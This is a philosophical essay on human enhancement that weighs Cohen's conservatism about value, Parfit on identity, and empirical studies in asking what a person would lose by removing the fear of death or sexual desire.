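In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable. He thinks there can be good reason to keep it even when we acknowledge that something more valuable could replace it. He argues that we can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular valuable thing it is or because of its special relation to us. He also thinks people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

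In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) explain the first way of valuing with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, someone who would make the exchange for even the smallest gain in beauty fails to value the statue, because she values beauty and treats *David* as a container for it. The second way explains why a woman may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one.

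Cohen applied this to human nature. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our faults, such as envy, even if they could. He suspected that this was partly because our faults are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. Unlike most defenders of human nature, Cohen doesn't have to explain why blind evolution should have produced something specially good, because if humans had evolved without envy, he could have given the same reason for keeping them that way. He thought that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias, and that justice always does.

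Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, accepts that Cohen's principle supports status quo bias and concludes that the bias is sometimes rational. A critic of enhancement can use the principle to explain why she rejects a change in either direction, because each would damage an existing way of life that has value. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, since the reasons for the change may still be stronger.

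Nebel doesn't think something is worth keeping merely because it exists. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right side of the road at no cost, reversing every sign and giving every driver vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would see no reason to refuse. By contrast, when God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, Job still has reason to wish he had kept the family he lost. Anna therefore has to ask whether her present way of grieving is more like driving on the left or more like Job's children.

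The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that we know people are irrationally attached to the status quo, and that Cohen's principle turns that attachment into a theory. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of the principle, and Nebel himself warns that people may use it as a rationalisation. But Job's refusal to see his children as replaceable doesn't look like a mistake he would correct if he thought more clearly.

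The step from children to character traits is the weaker one. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that people have reason to keep things because they become attached to what makes up their lives, and severing the tie is painful. Anna may be attached to her sense of humour in this way, but probably not to the number of months she takes to get over a death. A trait's history might also matter. As *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out, people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A trait that has shaped human life for thousands of years might have some of this value, which a trait the clinic installed last year would lack.

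The poisoned water case is also a problem for Cohen. By the time the chemical is about to disappear, people have long lived at their present level of intelligence and have built a way of life around it. Cohen's principle seems to give them some reason to preserve that way of life by adding more poison, yet hardly anyone feels even slightly inclined to do so. Either the reason is very weak in the case of intelligence, or the principle doesn't protect existing levels of a trait.

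In a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013) finds a deeper problem in treating existence as a source of extra value. Suppose Anna's temperament is worth 10 and gets a bonus of 3 because it exists, for a total of 13. She should then refuse to exchange it for one worth 12 but accept one worth 14. Now suppose she takes the 12 by mistake. Because it now exists, it also gets the bonus and counts as 15, so she should refuse the 14 she should have chosen originally. With these numbers, she should also accept a single change from 10 to 14 but refuse to make it in two equal steps, which is odd for a conservative.

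Bad traits are a bigger problem for Cohen's bias towards existing things. If existing makes a good thing count as better, perhaps it makes a bad thing count as worse. Suppose Anna's envy is worth −10, and −13 once we allow for its existing. She should exchange it for spite at −12. The spite then counts as −15, so she should exchange it for something at −14, and so on. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but her traits keep getting worse. Cohen could say that the bias applies only to good things, but Bader thinks he would need to explain why. Bader suggests that existing things have a status we should respect, and that adding to their value is the wrong way to express this. That seems a better account of Job, who wouldn't be consoled by learning that his new children were worth more than the old ones, even with value added to the old ones for having existed.

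Pugh and colleagues think the objection to enhancement fails mainly because it confuses improving something with replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. It could install electricity and still be the same college, but it might not be if it turned the chapel into a gym. In another of their examples, a man named Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage. He loses a trait to keep something he values far more. If we should preserve Charles and his marriage, the drug threatens neither. But this argument works only if Charles is still the same person after taking the drug.

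### Who is there to benefit?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells that made him more like the actress Greta Garbo at the age of thirty, in both body and mind. He called the range of possible operations the Combined Spectrum. At one end the surgeons replace a few cells and he barely changes. In each further case they replace slightly more, and at the far end they destroy him and make a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

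He would survive the operations that replace only a few cells, but not the last one. Yet it is hard to believe that, at some point in the range, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range the question "Would that person be me?" has no answer. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons would replace, and what the resulting person would be like, already knows everything there is to know about the case.

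He also concluded that we have reason to care about the psychological relation between ourselves now and the person who will be there later, rather than about identity. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same desire. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when there are at least half as many links as ordinarily hold from one day to the next. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of ninety may have few direct links with herself at ten, but a chain joins them. Parfit thought connectedness was more important than continuity.

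Suppose that each visit to the clinic destroys a tenth of the remaining psychological links between Anna and the woman who first walked in. After seven visits, 0.9⁷ of the links remain, or about 48 per cent, which is below Parfit's threshold of half for strong connectedness. After thirty visits, about 4 per cent remain. But Anna is still strongly connected after each visit to the person she was just before it, so the chain never breaks. If continuity is enough for survival, she is there at the end to enjoy the results, even though she has very few links left to the woman who made the first appointment.

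Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about one's own future as one's psychological connections to it weaken. Suppose Anna's life would be worth 10 without a modification and 12 with it, but the modification would remove a fifth of her connections. If she cares about her future in proportion to those connections, the new life is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 to her now, and she can refuse it without bias towards the status quo. Unlike Cohen's reason, this one doesn't require her present traits to have any special value. But ordinary ageing also weakens connections, so the comparison should be with Anna as she would have become without the modification, and a large enough gain would still outweigh the lost connections.

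Weak connections also would not entitle Anna to be careless about what comes afterwards. Parfit held that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. If the woman who leaves the clinic after thirty visits is barely connected to Anna, Anna is deciding for someone who is almost a stranger, and whether the result is good for that woman matters more than whether it would have pleased Anna.

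### Which changes do people refuse?

The calculation about the thirty visits treated all psychological links as equal, but most people don't see them that way. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments in which people judged how much various mental changes, caused for example by a brain transplant or a pill, would affect someone's identity. They judged moral traits the most essential. Memories mattered too, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception and basic cognition mattered least. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), by the same researchers, reports a survey of 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Damage to the patient's moral character was the main reason relatives felt that the patient was no longer the same person, and memory loss had no measurable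 effect. On these findings, Anna's magnetic sense would hardly count as a change in who she is, but a loss of compassion would.

People's judgments about whether someone remains the same person depend on the direction of a change as well as on what changes. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect*, Tobia (2015) used the case of a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read that he had been kind and became cruel, and others read the reverse. Those who read about the deterioration were more inclined to say that he was no longer the same person. Parfit's account does not obviously explain this, since the two stories describe the same change in opposite directions.

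One explanation is that people use "not the same person" to say that someone has changed a great deal, or for the worse. In *One: But Not the Same*, Schwenkler and colleagues (2022) revisited both kinds of experiment in two preregistered studies, looking at the names and pronouns participants used for the person before and after the change. They found no evidence that the differences affected judgements about whether there was one person or two. So when Anna's friends say that a treatment would make her a different person, they may just mean that they dislike what she would become, in which case the remark is not a further argument against the treatment.

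People's choices for themselves follow a similar pattern. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' summary of the research, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), lists the nineteen traits in order. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness were the least fundamental, self-control was near the middle, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness were the most fundamental. The concern participants cited most often was authenticity.

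A general dislike of change can't explain these results on its own, because it should apply to reflexes as much as to kindness. Moral objections don't seem to explain the refusals either. Participants' views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

Yet the preference for altering less fundamental traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. People also became more interested in the drug. Since the slogan didn't change what the drug did, the participants may have been easily led, or they may have cared all along about whether the drug would bring out something already in them. In the second case, their reluctance was about authenticity and would be weak evidence about whether more kindness is good.

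De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested the preference for the familiar more directly. Robert Nozick had asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and assumed most would refuse because they want more from life than pleasant experiences. De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay in it or leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay. This rose to 87 per cent when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 per cent still chose to stay when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

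If only contact with reality mattered, the students should have chosen to leave in every case. De Brigard took the results as evidence of status quo bias. But a student who stays keeps her mother, her friends and her half-finished degree, even if all of them are simulated, and Cohen would say that she has good reason to want these rather than more glamorous replacements. The experiment shows that people prefer the life they have, but not whether that preference is a mistake. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) reduced the influence of attachment by asking what would be best for a stranger, and the answers were almost evenly split. This suggests that much of the usual resistance to the machine comes from people's ties to their own lives.

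Anna can similarly imagine that she has always recovered from grief in two-thirds of the time it takes her now, and that the clinic is offering to lengthen her grief to its present length. If she would accept, she favours the longer grief for some reason other than familiarity, and should try to say what it is. If she would refuse, she favours whichever length she happens to have, and a defence like Cohen's will help her only if she can identify something valuable that she would lose by changing in either direction.

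## What would a person lose with the fear of death?

Few people would pay the clinic to make them more afraid of death. If Anna doesn't want to be less afraid either, she has to explain why the present amount is best, as she did with the length of her grief. But she first needs to know what the clinic would remove, because people use "the fear of death" for at least four things:

- the terror Anna sometimes feels at three in the morning when she thinks about no longer existing;
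- her belief that dying would be bad for her;
- her preference for going on living;
- the alarm that makes her jump out of the way of a lorry.

Alarm, terror and the wish to go on living usually occur together, but not always. Anna may jump before she has time to feel anything, and a very old man may want no more years and still be terrified of dying. Researchers have separated alarm from terror by stimulating the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps to organise responses to threats. *How do Faces Influence Behavior* (2026) describes eight people whose hearts and breathing sped up under this stimulation. Only one of them reported feeling afraid.

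The terror itself may be several fears. In Scientific American's *Embracing the Ultimate Unknown*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman says people are often more afraid of the unknown, of separation from those they love, or of damnation than of ceasing to exist. A treatment that stopped Anna worrying about hell might not ease her dread of leaving her mother alone.

### Is it a mistake to think that death is bad?

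In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that being dead can't be bad for anyone, because everything good or bad for us consists in what we experience and the dead experience nothing. He added that it is foolish to be distressed now by the prospect of something that won't distress us when it happens. His argument doesn't cover dying, which may hurt. If he is right, a clinic that removed both Anna's belief and her terror would be correcting an error.

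The Roman poet Lucretius defended the same view in *On the Nature of Things*. He thought the time after death was like the ages before we were born, which trouble nobody. He also suspected that people who dread decaying in a grave secretly imagine themselves standing beside the body, watching.

In "Death" (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that things other than experiences can be bad for us. He imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but something terrible has happened to him because of what he has lost. On Nagel's view, death is usually bad in the same way, because it deprives people of life that would have been good. Suppose Anna's life would contain 80 units of good if she lived to eighty-five and 30 if she died tonight. Dying tonight would deprive her of 50 units. But if her remaining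 years would be so painful that the longer life contained only 20, dying tonight would be better for her by 10 units.

An Epicurean can ask when Anna suffers this loss, since she isn't there to suffer it. Nagel answered that some misfortunes don't happen to a person at any particular time. He replied to Lucretius that Anna could die later than she will, but couldn't have been born much earlier, because a child born much earlier would have been somebody else. He wasn't sure that this fully explained why people regard the time before birth and the time after death so differently.

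Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* suggests a simpler explanation, that people care more about the future than the past. He imagined waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or faces one hour of it later today. Most people would hope that they had already had the ten hours. Parfit also described a man called Timeless, who lacks this bias and takes as much pleasure in looking back as others take in looking forward. The approach of death would trouble Timeless less, since he would still have his whole life to look back on. So the clinic could reduce Anna's terror by changing her attitude to time, and she could still believe that death is bad. But every pain she had ever suffered would then distress her as much as one still to come.

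Nagel's argument seems to me stronger than Epicurus's, and if Nagel is right, a treatment that removed Anna's belief would leave her mistaken about something important. That doesn't mean she ought to lie awake over it. People can believe that poverty in old age would be bad for them, and save for a pension, without panicking.

### A reason to be alive tomorrow

The preference for going on living is harder to remove than it sounds, and Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) helps to explain why. As Mitchell-Yellin describes the argument in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), Williams divided desires into two kinds. *Conditional* desires are for things people want if they are going to be alive, such as a good meal or a roof over their heads. *Categorical* desires, such as the desire to finish a book or fight for justice, give people a reason to live.

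Williams held that a desire to stay alive has to rest on desires for other things. Suppose the clinic deleted Anna's preference for living but not her desire to sing the *St Matthew Passion* next spring. She can't sing it if she is dead, so she would have a reason to form the preference again. To remove it permanently, the clinic would also have to remove her categorical desires, the ones that give her a reason to stay alive. Anna might still enjoy a hot bath, but she would have no reason to care whether she woke up tomorrow. That would be a much greater loss than losing her night terrors.

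The essay takes its title from a character in a play and an opera who has been biologically 42 for about 300 years. She is so bored that nothing gives her a reason to go on living. Williams thought this would eventually happen to anyone. In his view, Anna has reason to want a distant future only if the person living it is still her and that life could satisfy some of her present categorical desires. Over enough centuries, he argued, either those desires would change so much that the person was no longer Anna, or they would stop giving her a reason to live. He concluded that a person can die too late as well as too early.

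Many philosophers reject at least one step of this. People's personalities change a good deal even in an ordinary lifetime, and nobody concludes that an old woman is not the girl she once was. Some pleasures also seem endlessly repeatable, and whether someone gets bored may depend on her temperament. (Whether boredom is itself a trait worth keeping is a separate question.)

Mitchell-Yellin argues that if the bored woman has lost her categorical desires, then by Williams's own test she is no longer the same woman, so she can't be the one who became bored. If she still has them, they no longer move her, so having a desire can't be enough to give someone a reason to live. He proposes that people's reasons come from what they value. By valuing something, he means being disposed to think it good, to respond to it emotionally and see reasons for that response, and to protect or promote it. On this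 view, the main threat to a very long life is that the things a person values will disappear from the world.

### Does life need a deadline?

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that much of what we value depends on our having limited time. He says we understand a human life as a series of stages within a normal span, and that achievement, courage and even health make sense because loss is possible. A being with endless time could spend one century singing and the next gardening, so it would never have to decide which mattered more. Scheffler still thinks it reasonable to fear death. He says people can feel a peculiar kind of panic at the prospect that the very subject who is now thinking will stop existing, and he doesn't regard this panic as confused.

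One reply is that endless life wouldn't remove scarcity. Anna's niece will be six only once, and a choir can break up even if all its members live forever. If Mitchell-Yellin is right that valued things can vanish, an immortal would still have to choose what to do while each lasted. Scheffler could answer that such losses matter less to someone who will always have another choir to join, and I don't think the scarcity reply fully refutes his view.

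But Scheffler's argument concerns the limit on our lives, and the clinic would remove only the terror. Anna would still die at the same age and know it. She would lose what he describes only if she needed dread to remember that her time is short. Kaufman's experience suggests she wouldn't need it. He joined a 28-day game whose tasks included writing their own obituaries and walking through cemeteries, and at the end the players reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of direction. These are self-ratings from volunteers, and he mentions no comparison group. Still, thinking about death seems to have helped them while their anxiety was falling.

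Some psychologists have claimed that the fear has much deeper effects. According to terror management theory, people cling to their culture's values to control their terror of death, and reminders of death make them cling harder. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it, and the preference was stronger among those who had written about their own deaths. If the theory were right, removing Anna's fear might change her politics.

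*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Supporters of the theory disputed the analysis of an earlier version, and a short writing exercise can't settle what a lifetime of fear does to someone. But a claim that many people would have used to predict what Anna would lose has less support than it once seemed to.

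### Could the terror be worth having for its own sake?

Nagel's argument supports a belief, Williams's a desire, and Scheffler's a limit on how long people live. All three could be right even if the terror of death had no value for its own sake. We might make a better case for the terror from the emotional part of valuing. If valuing a thing includes responding emotionally to what happens to it, a woman who felt nothing at the prospect of losing her life might not fully value it, just as someone who felt nothing at his father's death might not have fully loved him.

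This seems to me the best argument for keeping some feeling about death, but that feeling could be sadness at leaving or gratitude for the time left rather than terror. In *Death* (2012), Shelly Kagan argues that fear is the wrong response to death because fear is appropriate when we don't know whether something bad will happen, and death is certain. He thinks it can be appropriate to fear dying unusually early, since that is uncertain, but only slightly if one is young and healthy. Scheffler would object that the panic he describes has nothing to do with the odds, and he may be right about what the panic is like. But even if panic is a reasonable response to the fact that we will die, a person isn't necessarily better for having it, and Anna can appreciate that fact without waking at three.

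The terror might still help protect people from suicide. Thomas Joiner, a psychologist who studies suicide, proposed in *Why People Die by Suicide* (2005) that a wish to die is most dangerous in people who have also lost much of their fear of death. Later tests have only modestly supported his theory. If it is even partly right, fear can protect people during a severe depression, when their reasons for living temporarily do not motivate them. If Anna has been depressed before, that would be a reason for her to hesitate before giving up the fear.

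### A woman without alarm

The best-known person with very little fear is a patient researchers call S.M. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, has destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her.

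S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. But in a pet shop she held one for over three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, though an employee kept telling her they weren't safe, and the researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. In a haunted house she walked ahead of a group of strangers and rated her fear 0 throughout. She also scored near the minimum on questionnaires about fear, including fear of dying.

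Over three months she rated 50 emotion words on 156 occasions. She gave six of them the lowest possible rating every time: "afraid", "nervous", "scared", "fearful", "guilty" and "ashamed". She often reported other emotions, laughed at funny films and shouted at disgusting ones.

Attackers have threatened her with a knife and a gun, and one nearly killed her in an act of domestic violence. She felt upset and angry but not afraid, and she did not act with urgency. Two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition thought her resilient, even heroic. Feinstein and his co-authors suggest that she may be immune to post-traumatic stress disorder, but they also conclude that she repeatedly returns to situations she should avoid. Her beliefs about danger were mostly sound, and she even guessed that the films would scare other people, but she lacked the alarm that makes people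 act on such beliefs in time.

The same research group later found that S.M. could be terrified. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked her and two other patients with the same kind of damage to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked. Only three of the 12 healthy participants did, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Before the test, the patients were calm, while many of the healthy participants started to sweat. During it, the patients gasped and tried to tear off their masks. All three said afterwards that they had been afraid of suffocating and dying, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack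 Brain's "Fear Center"*.

So S.M. had lost her alarm at external threats, but not her capacity for terror or her wish to live. The Iowa team suspects that a healthy amygdala normally inhibits panic. Six of the fifteen people tested panicked, including all three patients with amygdala damage. If the damage made no difference, all three would be among the six only about 4 per cent of the time (220 of 5,005 possible groups of six). This evidence is only suggestive, but a clinic that silenced Anna's amygdala might leave her calm in front of a lorry and more likely to panic when short of breath.

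Three patients are a very small sample, and people with similar damage differ. When Khalsa and Feinstein (2016) gave two such patients a drug that speeds up the heart, both became anxious but only one panicked. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (2009) notes that half of the patients in published reports can recognise fear in other people normally, and describes one patient who expresses a normal range of emotion. S.M. also lives in a poor, high-crime area, so nobody can say how many of the attacks she would have escaped with an intact amygdala. Besides reducing her fear, her injury affects how she reads faces and behaves with other people, and it may be related to those low ratings for guilt and shame.

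### A woman who never panics

Jo Cameron's case looks much happier. Doctors in Inverness noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on one for depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

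She has two unusual genetic variants that together weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and her blood contained about 70 per cent more of it than normal. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that reproducing the rarer variant in laboratory cells cut the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. Technology Networks' *The Genetic Root of a Woman's Inability To Feel Pain Has Been Identified* links the same changes to her low anxiety and fear.

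Cameron's condition also has drawbacks. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed she was hurt, and her hip had degenerated severely without causing her pain. She also forgets words mid-sentence. Mice with raised anandamide have trouble with short-term memory, so her forgetfulness may have the same cause as her calm. Most of her injuries seem to come from her insensitivity to pain rather than her lack of anxiety, but nobody can fully separate the two in her case.

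Cameron's life shows that a person can reach her late sixties, raise two children and be content without ever panicking, which gives some encouragement to those who, like the philosopher David Pearce, want to abolish suffering by biological means. It can't show how often such a life turns out well, because a woman with the same genes who died young in a painless accident would not have lived to see a surgeon at 66, as Cameron did. We also can't tell from her low score for everyday worry whether she minds the thought of dying. The clinic couldn't copy her condition at present. Several companies have developed drugs that block FAAH, but Mikaeili and colleagues report that none has passed human trials, and that one caused a fatal brain reaction, apparently through its effects on something other than FAAH.

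### Less afraid, and more willing to live

Trials of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, come closer to removing only the terror. *Unlocking the healing power of psilocybin* (2024) describes the two main trials, both from 2016, in people with life-threatening cancer who were anxious or depressed. Ross and colleagues gave 29 patients psychotherapy with a single dose of either psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing. Griffiths and colleagues gave 51 patients a high dose of psilocybin in one session and a dose too low to have much effect in another, five weeks apart.

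*Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the patients in the Griffiths trial had clinically meaningful improvements in mood and anxiety at six months. In the Ross trial, 60 to 80 per cent still had clinically meaningful reductions in anxiety after six and a half months, and *Pharmacological Management of Anxiety in End‐of‐Life Care* (2026) adds that their attitudes to death had improved.

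Agin-Liebes and colleagues (2020) followed the Ross patients for longer. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* (2025) gives their average scores on a scale of general distress as 16.45 before treatment, 4.38 after six to eight months, 7.13 after 3.2 years and 7.34 after 4.5 years. Less than a quarter of the initial drop in distress had reversed by then. Death anxiety and thoughts of suicide also stayed lower. This matters for Anna because it suggests that people can become less afraid of death without caring less about being alive, and these patients seem, if anything, to have wanted life more.

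The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Only about half of the original 29 patients took part in the later follow-up, mainly because many had died. By then every patient had received psilocybin, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. Patients who had vivid visions also knew they had received psilocybin and not the vitamin. And because the treatment lifted depression and hopelessness as well as fear, it is hard to say what losing the fear did by itself.

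It also matters how the fear went away. Some people come out of a psychedelic session convinced that consciousness survives death. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), Chris Letheby discusses the worry that the drug works by giving patients a comforting delusion, and argues that much of the benefit comes from loosening their preoccupation with themselves. If he is right, Anna could lose the terror and keep a true belief about death. Otherwise, her calm would depend on a false belief, which is a loss on any theory that counts knowledge among the things that are good for people.

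Anna doesn't have cancer, and her fear is much milder than these patients' was. It might lead her to see a doctor when she finds a lump, or it might make her put off going. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics on attitudes towards death* (2025) found only three studies that measured how a fall in death anxiety related to people's lives later on. Those studies linked the fall to greater well-being and fewer obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but the review calls for research on possible harms too.

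## What would a person lose with sexual desire?

In Plato's *Republic*, an old man called Cephalus recalls someone asking the playwright Sophocles, in his old age, whether he could still make love to a woman. Sophocles answered that he had been very glad to escape from it, as if from "a mad and furious master". Cephalus agrees with him and says that old age brings a certain peace and freedom from such concerns (translation in Sententiae Antiquae, *A Sophoclean Sex Sententia*, 2016).

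Sophocles sounds like someone pleased with the clinic's second treatment, and he judges the loss of desire by the values he holds after it. But he could have given the same reason for welcoming the loss beforehand, because he apparently felt that he had obeyed desire as people obey a master, against his own judgement. That reason doesn't apply to Anna if her desire mostly leads her towards people she is glad to have met.

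Cephalus also tells Socrates that he gained a greater delight in good conversation as the satisfactions of the body decayed, according to the translation on Perseids, an online library of classical texts. Anna is thirty, but both men lost desire late in life. By then Sophocles had fathered children and written a famous choral ode to the power of love, in *Antigone*.

### What depends on sexual desire?

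Much of what people associate with sexual desire might survive without it. Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues (2013), in *If I Could Just Stop Loving You*, borrow a scheme from the anthropologist Helen Fisher, who traces love to three brain systems:

- lust, the craving for sexual gratification, which depends largely on testosterone and oestrogen;
- attraction, which fixes a person's attention on one partner and brings exhilaration and obsessive thoughts;
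- attachment, the calm and security of a long partnership, which involves the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin.

People can feel any of these without the others. In a survey for her book *Love and Limerence* (1979), the psychologist Dorothy Tennov found that 61 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men had been infatuated with someone without feeling any need for sex.

Mating can also happen without attachment. Prairie voles normally form lasting pairs, but females given a drug that blocked either oxytocin or dopamine still mated and showed no preference for their partner afterwards. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on human couples.

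But the systems affect one another. Testosterone can stimulate the production of vasopressin, and sex releases hormones that seem to help form and maintain bonds. If Anna lost her desire, she would keep her capacity for attachment but lose one of the main ways strangers become attached. So desire probably matters more for starting a partnership than for keeping one. A couple who have been together for forty years have children, habits and jokes to hold them together, while a single woman of thirty without desire might never form a lasting partnership.

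The same may be true of art. Sophocles wrote *Oedipus at Colonus* when he was close to ninety, so if Cephalus's story is true, a great poet can keep working after losing sexual desire. But Sophocles could draw on his memories of it. A poet who had never felt desire would have to write about it from observation and other people's books, which is how some novelists who have never killed anyone write very well about murderers.

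### When having less is an improvement

Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* that lowering a capacity can be an enhancement, although most writers on enhancement discuss raising one, such as memory or attention. On their *welfarist* definition, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that makes a good life more likely in that person's circumstances, whether it raises or lowers a capacity.

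Earp and his co-authors give the examples of a trauma counsellor who feels her clients' pain so strongly that she can't do her job, soldiers who might take a drug to make their memories of war less intense, and people who remember their own past in such detail that it gets in the way of daily life. Healthy people can benefit too, as when concert performers take beta blockers to calm ordinary nerves. Earp and his co-authors expect such cases especially where living conditions have changed since human traits evolved. For example, a hunger that suited scarcity can lead to obesity when people have plenty of cheap food. One could say something similar about sexual desire, since people no longer need to have many children for a few to survive.

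In the 2013 article, Earp and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to drugs against unwanted love. Their main case is Bonnie, a Canadian woman whose husband beat her and dislocated her shoulder several times. Part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he wept and apologised she fell in love with him again. They say a drug to end her love would be easiest to justify under four conditions: the love is clearly harmful, she wants to take the drug, it helps her pursue her considered goals against her immediate feelings, and she can't overcome the love without it. They suggest the fourth may be too strict, because it might be cruel to insist that she get over him without a drug if she could do so only after long and severe suffering.

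*The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (Long, 2025) compares an anti-love drug to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. Someone who has decided to leave a partner knows that her resolve may weaken, so she takes the drug in advance so that it holds. Long uses this comparison to answer the objection that feelings altered by a drug are inauthentic. He argues that the person's wish to stay away and her wish to go back are both already her own, and the drug strengthens the one she endorses on reflection.

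This is a good defence of Bonnie, but it supports Anna's treatment only if desire also keeps making Anna break a resolution. Finding desire a distraction is a much weaker complaint. The two treatments also differ in how much they remove. Earp and his co-authors quote a woman who had left an abusive boyfriend ten months earlier and had since broken off every new relationship because she still wanted him. A drug that ended that one attachment might allow her to love somebody else, whereas Anna would no longer desire anyone after her treatment.

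Existing drugs are closer to Anna's treatment than to Bonnie's. Krueger and Kaplan (2001) gave drugs that block or lower testosterone to 12 men with harmful or unwanted sexual urges. Many improved, and two kept an ordinary interest in sex while losing much of the unwanted kind. But all 12 had complications, and some lost all sexual feeling and became severely depressed. *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love* (2024) predicts that nobody will soon produce a safe and effective drug against love itself.

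### Changing the circumstances instead

The welfarist definition has an awkward result when the problem lies in a person's circumstances. Suppose Anna is attracted to women and lives in a town that would shun her for it. Say her well-being there is 4, and would be 6 if a treatment removed her desire. The treatment counts as an enhancement because it raises her well-being in those circumstances. Yet if she moved away, or the town became more tolerant, her well-being would be 10 with her desire intact. The definition compares the treatment only with doing nothing, not with these better options.

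Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Neil Levy that it is often better to change the environment than the person. In the 2013 article they say that the harm in same-sex love, or in love between members of different Indian castes, comes from prejudice, and that the prejudice should change. They still think an adult who has reflected carefully may sometimes be justified in taking the drug, because she has to live in the world as it is now. They seem right that she may take it, but it would be strange to conclude that the defect was her desire rather than the prejudice.

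In 2012 an Israeli newspaper reported that psychiatric drugs were being used to suppress sexual feelings in ultra-Orthodox students, at the request of rabbis and marriage counsellors. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu acknowledge in *The Medicalization of Love* (2015) that even commentators who agreed with them about particular cases warned about the wider social consequences. If a drug is available, a community has less reason to ask whether its rules are too strict.

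The same kind of argument can support increasing desire. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012), in *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)*, attribute much of the fragility of modern marriage to a mismatch between people's values, their evolved psychology and their surroundings. They propose drugs that strengthen love, and suggest that parents may sometimes have a duty to take them. But changing any of the three could remove the mismatch, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the psychology is what should change.

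Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, objects that the welfarist account builds a value judgement into its definition and doesn't adequately define well-being. Anna's case shows why the definition of well-being matters. If well-being is pleasure, she has to weigh the pleasure she would lose against the frustration she would avoid. If it is the satisfaction of desires, the treatment seems suspiciously easy to recommend to anyone lonely, because it removes their unsatisfied desires. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, so by that standard the treatment, like the counting pill, might take an ability away from Anna.

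### Desire as a tie between people

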